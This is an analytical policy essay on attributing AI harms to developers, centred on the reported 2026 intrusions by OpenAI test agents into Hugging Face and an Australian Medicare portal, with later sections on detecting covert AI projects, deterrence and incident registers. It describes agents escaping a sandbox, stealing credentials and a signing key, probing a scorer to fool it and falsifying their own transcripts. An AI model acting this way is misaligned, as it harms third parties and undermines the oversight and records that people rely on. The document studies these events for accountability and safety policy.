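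How much harm the maker could have prevented depends on how much that stranger had to add. If the released model could already produce fake nudes of real people, the maker could have prevented a good deal of harm by filtering its training data or not releasing the model. If an abuser had to train the model on thousands more images, filtering might only have slowed the abuser down. Investigators could compare the original with the adapted version to see which case fits better. The City Attorney's account of further training suggests the second case, but the complaints describe the models in general and do not measure how much any one adaptation contributed.

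It also matters when the maker learned of the abuse. Chiu's argument against Apple and Google was that they had been warned and could still act. Once warned, a model's maker can do little about its last release but can change the next one. Holding it responsible for releases after the warning therefore seems fairer and more likely to prevent harm than holding it responsible for earlier ones.

Websites that distribute adapted models are in a position closer to Apple's. They can remove a version plainly built for abuse, and they may have account records for the uploader. They would have to judge some borderline cases, since an adaptation for making lawful pornography of fictional people may also work on a photograph of a real person.

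## Tracing the AI agent intrusions of 2026 to their developers

Several of the AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unlike the makers of nudify services, who hid from investigators, these companies are on every list of frontier developers. Even so, it could take months to learn whose system was responsible, and often even the developer did not know at first.

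### From intrusion to admission at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents on a test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, in a system that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped that system and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July.

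Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model powered the system. It considered either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without safeguards, but did not mention the possibility that the intrusion came from a developer's own test.

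OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. (That date comes from OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, works from a talk that OpenAI gave in August and puts the first contact on 16 July.)

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network, which staff linked to ExploitGym. The agents had been keeping files in an account on another company's storage service, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two while responding to the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility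 on 21 July.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI's staff therefore knew on 27 June whose agents were misbehaving, but this knowledge had little value because it did not change their decision.

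### What the victim's records could show

Hugging Face, on its own, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct when the agents had entered, what they had reached and which credentials they had taken. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer on the US Entity List.

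Hugging Face later explained that it had recovered the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented space for running programs (quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). The company also found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

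The attacker's interest in those datasets might have suggested an AI laboratory, and the server name pointed to OpenAI. But a criminal could also want the datasets, and OpenAI might have been another victim of the same attacker. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the server name by 16 July.

Only OpenAI's records could establish how many agents took part, which models they ran on and what they were trying to do. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents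 ran on an internal research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had never intended to release the internal model, so a register of released models would not have led Hugging Face to it.

In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. But after reading the agents' messages and reasoning in the logs, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Hiding the solutions would not stop an agent from trying to fool the scorer, but removing impossible tasks might.

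The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, which did not include how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, but the researchers could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the researchers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

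They checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. This check is useful, though the messages, like the transcripts, came from OpenAI. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it.

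The attribution to OpenAI is very strong because evidence from both companies matched and OpenAI had little reason to admit to something it had not done. The details of what the agents did and why are less certain.

### Intrusions that came to light later

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August while reviewing past training, and emailed a publicly available government address on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

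The government therefore learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found out at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the intrusion, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. There were also delays on the government's side, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces through emails and texts.

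Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google did not confirm this until September, after a press report.

A later case went much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when an agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours. It also reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not.

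| Intrusion | Who identified the developer | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Matching credentials, storage account and server name | 9 days from the start of the attack until OpenAI made the connection |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | Review of past training | 84 days until it told the government |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models, from April | Anthropic | Apparently its own test records | Three to four months until it disclosed the earliest |
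| Three companies entered by a Gemini model, May | The press, then Google | Press report and Google's confirmation | Three to five months until Google confirmed it |
| New South Wales government, around the end of September | OpenAI | Real-time monitoring | Less than 48 hours until it told the state |

The delays are only roughly comparable, because some end with a private warning and others with a public statement. The sample is also biased towards intrusions that somebody could trace. All five involve large companies that keep detailed records and have reputations to protect. A criminal running a downloaded model would not warn the victim, and investigators would have to trace a human operator, as with the nudify services.

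The table leaves out many cases. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

### What identification led to

By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. These steps resulted from the attribution, and they depended on identifying the model as well as the company. If OpenAI had known only that one of its models was responsible, it would have had to stop far more work or accept more risk.

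The reasons for later pauses are less clear. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The attack was one likely reason, but OpenAI might have paused some of the work anyway because it was preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. The Press Trust of India linked a broader pause in September to an agent that had evaded internet controls on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

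In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei was arguing for slower AI development generally, so the Hugging Face attack was probably only part of the reason. The METR and Redwood visit had been a small trial of the arrangement. After the attack, METR had also proposed that outsiders investigate such incidents, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

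In Australia, OpenAI's email prompted a rapid government review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not release the findings. Services Australia runs the portal and also helped carry out the review, which is another reason to publish the findings.

The committee that held the parliamentary hearing on 6 October was also examining copyright and data centres, so it would probably have questioned AI companies anyway, but not about Medicare. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will set up an AI regulator and require companies to report breaches, through legislation planned for 2027. The government had announced a new AI office earlier in 2026 and was developing national AI standards.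 The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) already described AI laws for 2027 two weeks after OpenAI's email. The breach probably strengthened these plans more than it created them.

An official confirmed on 30 September that the American Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that month that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, although it may have changed what the agency asked. The European Commission sent its information requests in August, the first month it could, so they may not have been a response to the disclosure either.

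Nobody appears to have been charged. Schneier asked why prosecutors did not charge OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Such laws generally require intent, which is one obstacle to prosecution. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

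Australian police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent a model from causing harm, which could apply even if nobody at the company intended harm.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that names whoever runs the agent. A website owner who found suspicious activity could read the label in the site's records instead of waiting for the developer to come forward. With such a label, Services Australia could in principle have learned in June that the visitor was OpenAI's. But it apparently did not notice anything wrong, and a label would not have alerted it.

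Labels would probably have helped even less at Hugging Face. The agents went through other people's accounts and servers, where a label could have been lost. OpenAI could have added labels at the edge of its network, out of the agents' reach, but the agents had already found ways around the controls there. A criminal with a downloaded model has no reason to add a label.

Labels also have drawbacks. They would reveal which company was researching what, and a website could use them to block a competitor's agents. Attackers could copy a label to get another developer blamed. Digital signatures would make copying harder if the developer kept the signing keys safe, but OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from one of the company's internal systems.

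An easier option is for victims to share their evidence with likely developers. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact by 17 July, three days before they linked the intrusion to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had shared the account and server names it had found by then, OpenAI might have recognised its own. But the victim would be giving sensitive details to a possible culprit, who could deny involvement or delete records, so going through a government cybersecurity agency might be safer. The agency could put the same questions to all the frontier developers, who are few enough to contact in a day.

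### Keeping logs and telling victims

Identifying an agent months after an intrusion requires records from the time. OpenAI is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, which it could not do if it had deleted the data after 30 days. The review covers about 50 petabytes, uses around 7,000 dedicated AI chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, three months would cost about $45 million. A small developer could not afford this, and might instead need to keep a summary of which outside systems its agents had contacted.

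Logs can also be incomplete or false. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were missing small pieces, and the researchers had to estimate when each action happened because the transcripts did not record it. Agents had deliberately falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The successful falsifications that the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable agent might hide its changes better. A useful rule would therefore require developers to store logs where agents cannot alter them. If the rule covered customers' agents as well as internal tests, it would also create a large store of private information that someone could steal.

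A duty to notify victims would address the delay between discovering an intrusion and warning its victims. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome such a duty, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify victims. The American state deadlines are for reports to the state, so a victim might still not be told.

If the law had required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, the warning would have come 7 to 37 days earlier, but still at least 47 days after the agent got in. Better monitoring would have saved more time. The New South Wales case suggests that monitoring can do this, but it is only one example, and OpenAI reported it days before appearing at a parliamentary hearing.

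Quick warnings will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, but Kwon now thinks sending them is better than waiting. That seems right for an intrusion, because a victim can change its passwords before it knows who had them. Lawmakers should also say where to send a warning. OpenAI sent its warning to a general inbox. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, but the government was not formally told then.

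### Is it safer to stay silent?

OpenAI attracted scrutiny after it came forward. Within three days, other AI executives were demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026), and by October OpenAI's chief strategy officer had apologised in Sydney. Google confirmed its intrusions only after the press had reported them, and it does not seem to have made a comparable public apology.

This comparison doesn't prove that disclosure was the cause. The Hugging Face attack was large, and the victim had already announced it and gone to the authorities. Much of the criticism in Australia was about how long OpenAI had waited, so it might have been criticized less if it had disclosed earlier. Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions without being asked and also had to answer questions in Sydney, but executives from Google and Microsoft attended too, and the American inquiry covers the whole industry.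 Any developer that successfully hides an intrusion is missing from the comparison, which makes staying silent look riskier than it is.

Developers can still have a strong incentive to stay silent. If disclosing an intrusion costs a developer $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will otherwise find out, silence is cheaper on average unless being caught costs more than $100 million. For an intrusion like the one at Medicare, the chance of discovery may be even lower.

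Australia's plans would change companies' incentives to disclose intrusions. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which makes disclosure less risky, and the new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties on those that do wrong. Neither change makes a hidden intrusion more likely to be discovered. Random checks of developers' logs could do that, much as OSHA audits a sample of employers' injury reports, but inspectors would need the access to internal records that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood voluntarily and on its own terms.

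## Detecting secret AI projects

OpenAI could trace its agents because it had kept their records. Investigators looking for a covert project, one whose existence or scale its developer hides, have no such records and no company to question. They have to look for things the project can hardly do without, such as chips, electricity and staff. Published research on detecting covert projects consists mostly of engineering estimates and comparisons with arms control, with few tests on real sites.

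*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of developer that might secretly break an international agreement to halt dangerous AI work. A state could run a hidden programme with excellent security, a well-known company could continue forbidden research, or academics with little money could do so out of conviction. No single detection method will find them all, because the state programme might fill a warehouse with chips while the academics might need only one computer.

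### Chips without a known owner

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could in principle count the chips produced and subtract those whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten do this roughly in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), using Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners combined. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

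That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It isn't very reassuring, because a million chips comparable to H100s would have about five times the computing power of Google's site in Omaha.

Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is installed, and the last recorded buyer may be a reseller. US rules already require exporters to find out who will ultimately use a chip, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to track other important components as well.

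Sales records are most useful for detecting projects that need thousands of chips, since a few dozen missing chips could be an accounting error. New chips are also easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement began.

### Power, heat and satellite images

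A data centre's visibility depends heavily on its size. The table, based on estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten, gives size as the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100s | Steady power use | Usual cooling | How well it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Badly, because few buildings of its size have such equipment |
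| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Well, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Very well, because it fits in a 12-metre container and 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software written by Joshua Clymer examined satellite images and recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and an intelligence agency may well do better, but the result fits what is known about cooling equipment.

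Infrared images can add evidence that a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, but they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses satellite images to assess what states have told it and to plan inspections. That seems a sensible model for AI, since an image could justify an inspection but would seldom prove what the computers were doing.

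Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI chips draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Investigators also need the electricity company's help, which a state hiding its own project could refuse. Such a state could also refuse to let foreign aircraft fly overhead, but satellites don't need its permission.

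A site too small to recognise in satellite images can still train a large model, given enough time. On the assumptions used earlier for Omaha, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 15 days. A site with 1,000 would take about five months.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buried data centres with the methods governments already have for detecting underground construction.

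Secret research can be even smaller. Scher cites an analysis which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer trying to build a frontier model would eventually need so many chips that it would be easier to find.

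### Specialists and their messages

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. A government could look for several who leave their jobs at about the same time, stop publishing and join an obscure employer. Financial records might show who is paying them or renting chips for them.

Such movements are ambiguous, because researchers also leave to found ordinary start-ups, and companies keep legitimate work secret from competitors. They are most informative about projects that must recruit dozens of experts, and would not expose an academic working alone. They may also become less useful for detecting large projects. If AI systems take over most AI research, as Scher considers possible, a covert project could need very few people.

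Intercepted communications can reveal things that photographs cannot, such as a project's purpose and progress. Their usefulness depends on how much the participants say over networks an agency can reach, rather than on how many chips they have. Monitoring a known laboratory is also much easier than finding an unknown one, because the agency has to decide whose messages to collect.

Intercepts may also become less trustworthy. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, imagines a country that generates ten convincing fake telephone calls for every real call of intelligence value. An agency could record every call and still not know which to believe. A human source might know that a particular call took place, even without knowing what was said, and this could help the agency identify the real recording.

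### Whistleblowers and spies

Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to deal with covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state programme would be unlikely to pay a fine, so another government would probably have to fund the reward.

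A project's risk of leaking depends more on how many people know about it than on how many chips it uses. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which discusses companies secretly using AI to automate AI research, notes that this risk grows with the number of people who know and the importance of the development. A programme with 1,000 staff is therefore much more likely to leak than a team of ten. But a government may keep even a large staff quiet through fear, for example by imprisoning informants' relatives.

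Spies can approach people who would never contact a hotline. In the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, discusses how they might do so. He gives his own views on what officers should do and makes few claims about current practice.

He argues that every case officer, the person who recruits and meets foreign sources, needs basic training in AI. An officer already knows to report a conversation about terrorism, but might ignore one about a chip-making technique because he didn't understand it. Useful information could also concern evasion of export controls, the security of a model, or an incident in which developers lost control of one. Headquarters can supply deeper expertise once the officer notices something worth reporting.

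AI specialists may also have unusual reasons to talk. Some will respond to the argument that the West must stay ahead of China. Others, Mulligan suggests, worry so much about the technology that this rivalry seems trivial to them, and they will want to hear that the United States would develop AI carefully. They could reveal things a satellite cannot observe, such as a leader's intentions or the contents of a computer with no network connection.

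The main weakness of human sources is that they may lie. They have long invented information for money or to keep their jobs, and language models can now help them produce plausible stories and supporting documents. The problem may be worse for AI than for most subjects, since intelligence officers often cannot judge the technical details. Mulligan mentions a system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to be less accurate in the field. AI-assisted surveillance also makes it more dangerous for officers to meet a source and check the story in person.

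### Verification in layers

Under an international agreement, governments could inspect one another's facilities as well as spy on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI, including security features on the chips, equipment outside the chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Outside the chips, for example, inspectors could tap the network to analyse the data passing through it, or use sensors to estimate the amount of computation. They could also rerun part of a declared job to check that the result matched. With several layers, a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

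Most of this verification covers chips that inspectors already know about, but it can also hinder hidden projects, because a state that has to account for what its declared chips are doing cannot easily use them for secret work. An earlier paper by Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), notes that undeclared chips could also be inside a declared data centre, so inspectors should not assume that a hidden project would be at an undeclared site.

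Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, including the one by Baker and his co-authors. They found that the proposals concentrate on stopping known chips from being misused and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Yet inspectors who can't find hidden facilities can check only what each country chooses to show them.

A right to inspect any site at short notice might solve part of this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher reports that no member has ever demanded one. A country may hesitate because it could be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) likewise expect political as well as technical barriers, especially to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

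### Combining weak evidence

Several weak signals can together make a strong case. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a foreign ministry is running a covert project. They then learn of a missing shipment of chips, a steady electricity load at a warehouse, and an informant's claim that the ministry is training a model. Each signal is three times as likely if the project exists as if it does not.

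If the signals are independent, the analysts can multiply:

1/19 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19

Odds of 27 to 19 equal a probability of about 59 per cent. Each signal alone would have raised it only to 14 per cent.

If the informant had heard about the chips and the warehouse and invented a story to fit them, his report adds nothing, and the probability is 32 per cent (odds of 9 to 19). If all three signals came from one event, such as an ordinary cloud company moving into the warehouse and starting a rumour, they should count as one signal, and the probability is 14 per cent again. Analysts who missed the connection would still put it at 59 per cent. A 14 per cent chance might justify asking for an inspection, but even 59 per cent would be a poor basis for an attack.

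Good security can also cause several agencies to miss the same project. A developer that guards its purchases carefully will probably also choose its staff and communications carefully, so if five agencies each find nothing, the same precautions may have defeated them all. The layers of detection that Baker and colleagues propose are valuable to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

### How much could a state hide?

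*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both the diversion and the American countermeasures are competent. A reader quotes the interval in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions.

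The discussion's median estimate for such a project is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for detection. At the rate in the table above, that many H100s would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than the largest AI data centre had in November 2026. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but China would probably still have to spread them over several sites, and somebody might notice any one of them.

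The estimate is of the amount of hidden computing power, not the probability that anyone would detect the project. The AI Futures Project comes closer to that probability, estimating that a covert project in its scenario would have a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. That does not mean a 90 per cent chance of detection, because a project could stay secret but be too slow. One reader objected that China might gain from such a project even if it failed, as long as the agreement slowed the United States down.

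All these figures are judgements. The group says its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Even under its more optimistic assumptions, small covert projects would be possible. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. One per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would still be about 200,000 chips.

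### Can states deter what they cannot see?

Some writers would rely on threats instead of an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn superintelligence into permanent dominance. If every state expects this, none gains by seeking dominance.

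The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence would require states to observe one another's progress, which is harder than the theory's proponents acknowledge. The evidence on computing power supports him, because a rival can count data centres from above but cannot see a better algorithm. If a state misses a rival's project, it will not make its threat in time. It may also wrongly believe that a harmless project is close to superintelligence, attack it, and start a conflict that nobody wanted.

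Others share this doubt. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, calls the theory's red lines "unclear and unmonitorable". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think visibility into AI projects is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. They add that stable deterrence would require security at AI projects to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work. A laboratory that protected itself properly against foreign spies would therefore make deterrence less stable.

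In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer the theory's critics by arguing that, even without the theory, capable states would probably threaten projects they saw as endangering their survival, and that the right measures could make this situation more stable. If they are correct, poor visibility is a reason to improve inspection and communication, since giving up the theory would not remove the threats. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that deterrence is dangerous, but a weaker one to Arnold, because a state can't credibly threaten a project it hasn't found.

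### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1962 is a warning against the opposite mistake of seeing a threat that is not there. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Some intelligence estimates projected hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sought to speed up American missile programmes soon after taking office.

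In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate, which drew on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but its build-up continued. Domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services helped drive the programme, as did the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. That belief made more missiles seem necessary for defence, and each additional American missile gave Soviet leaders a real reason to build their own.

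A mistaken report of a secret AI project could work in the same way. Officials who believed it might relax safety rules at home to catch up, and the supposed leader would then see a real race and join it. The error might also last longer, because missile launchers were large enough to photograph from space, while a small data centre looks like a supermarket from above. A country falsely accused of hiding one might be unable to clear itself without letting foreign inspectors into any building they chose.

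## Who should hold the names, and what can go wrong

A false report of a secret AI project can do harm even if only a few officials read it. When governments keep standing lists of developers, many more people may rely on an entry, including suppliers, customers and other governments. Officials therefore have to decide who may see each part of a list, how much evidence an entry needs, and how a company can get a mistake corrected.

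### Public or confidential to government?

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would let only the government read what developers disclose to the kind of register she helped propose in 2023, much as a tax office sees a company's accounts without publishing them. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but not a frontier model that its developer keeps on its own computers. Officials therefore depend on what the developer tells them, and it will presumably tell them more if its competitors cannot read the answers. Hadfield treats public transparency as a separate goal, which lawmakers could pursue through other rules at the same time.

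The argument for publicity is that officials may fail to act on a warning. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point out that better-informed customers can choose safer products and that campaigners can press for better rules. They also note that tobacco companies hid evidence that their products were harmful for about fifty years. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, which supports New York's law, claims that AI companies have already broken voluntary promises and undercut one another on safety. If so, a company that expects journalists to read its safety record has more reason to improve it than one that reports only to an understaffed office.

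The two arguments are partly about different facts. Publishing a developer's name and accident record reveals few trade secrets, and most customers would learn little about whether to trust the developer from its training methods.

New York, by contrast, will let the public know which companies build frontier models there, but not which of them have had an accident. The state must publish the names of registered companies, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from its freedom of information law. From 2028 the state's AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out the names. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that developers' assessments of risks from internal use are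 exempt too. California treats incident reports in much the same way, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

### Different readers for different facts

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a more detailed division. They sort what a developer knows into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Who receives it |
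|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Model design, training compute, upcoming training runs, data centre locations | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents, near misses, dangerous abilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

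A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part. Government agencies with good security would know which developer had sent a report, while companies and experts might get a version without the name. A cybersecurity agency might receive the reports on hacking, and a biosecurity agency those on biology.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure, but it may also make the model a better product, so a developer could call it a commercial secret and keep it from rivals who need it. Under the rule that only contributors receive information, a small developer without the staff to write reports would hear nothing about a flaw in a method that it and the large developers both use. An exception for urgent warnings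 would solve this and still leave the large developers with a reason to contribute.

Leaving out names works badly when there are few developers. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expects New York's law to apply to a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the list has five companies and the annual report describes one serious accident without naming the company, the four that had no accident also come under suspicion, and a rival who recognises the test involved may know which company it was anyway. Publishing only combined figures avoids this, but then readers can't tell whether three accidents happened at one company or at three. Engineers can learn from an anonymous report, but it is little use to a hospital choosing a supplier.

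*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) suggests a compromise for records of important decisions at AI companies. A supervisor could withhold a record's contents for a stated reason and period, but could not hide the fact that the record exists. New York could treat accidents the same way if lawmakers changed the exemption. It would promptly announce that a company had filed a report, then publish the details once the victims had repaired the flaw. Companies might become slower to call something an accident, so the state would also have to penalise late reports.

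### Sharing reports between authorities

California and New York have different deadlines for reporting incidents. If a developer used all the time each state allows, California could learn of an accident 12 days after New York, and a state without an AI law might never hear of it.

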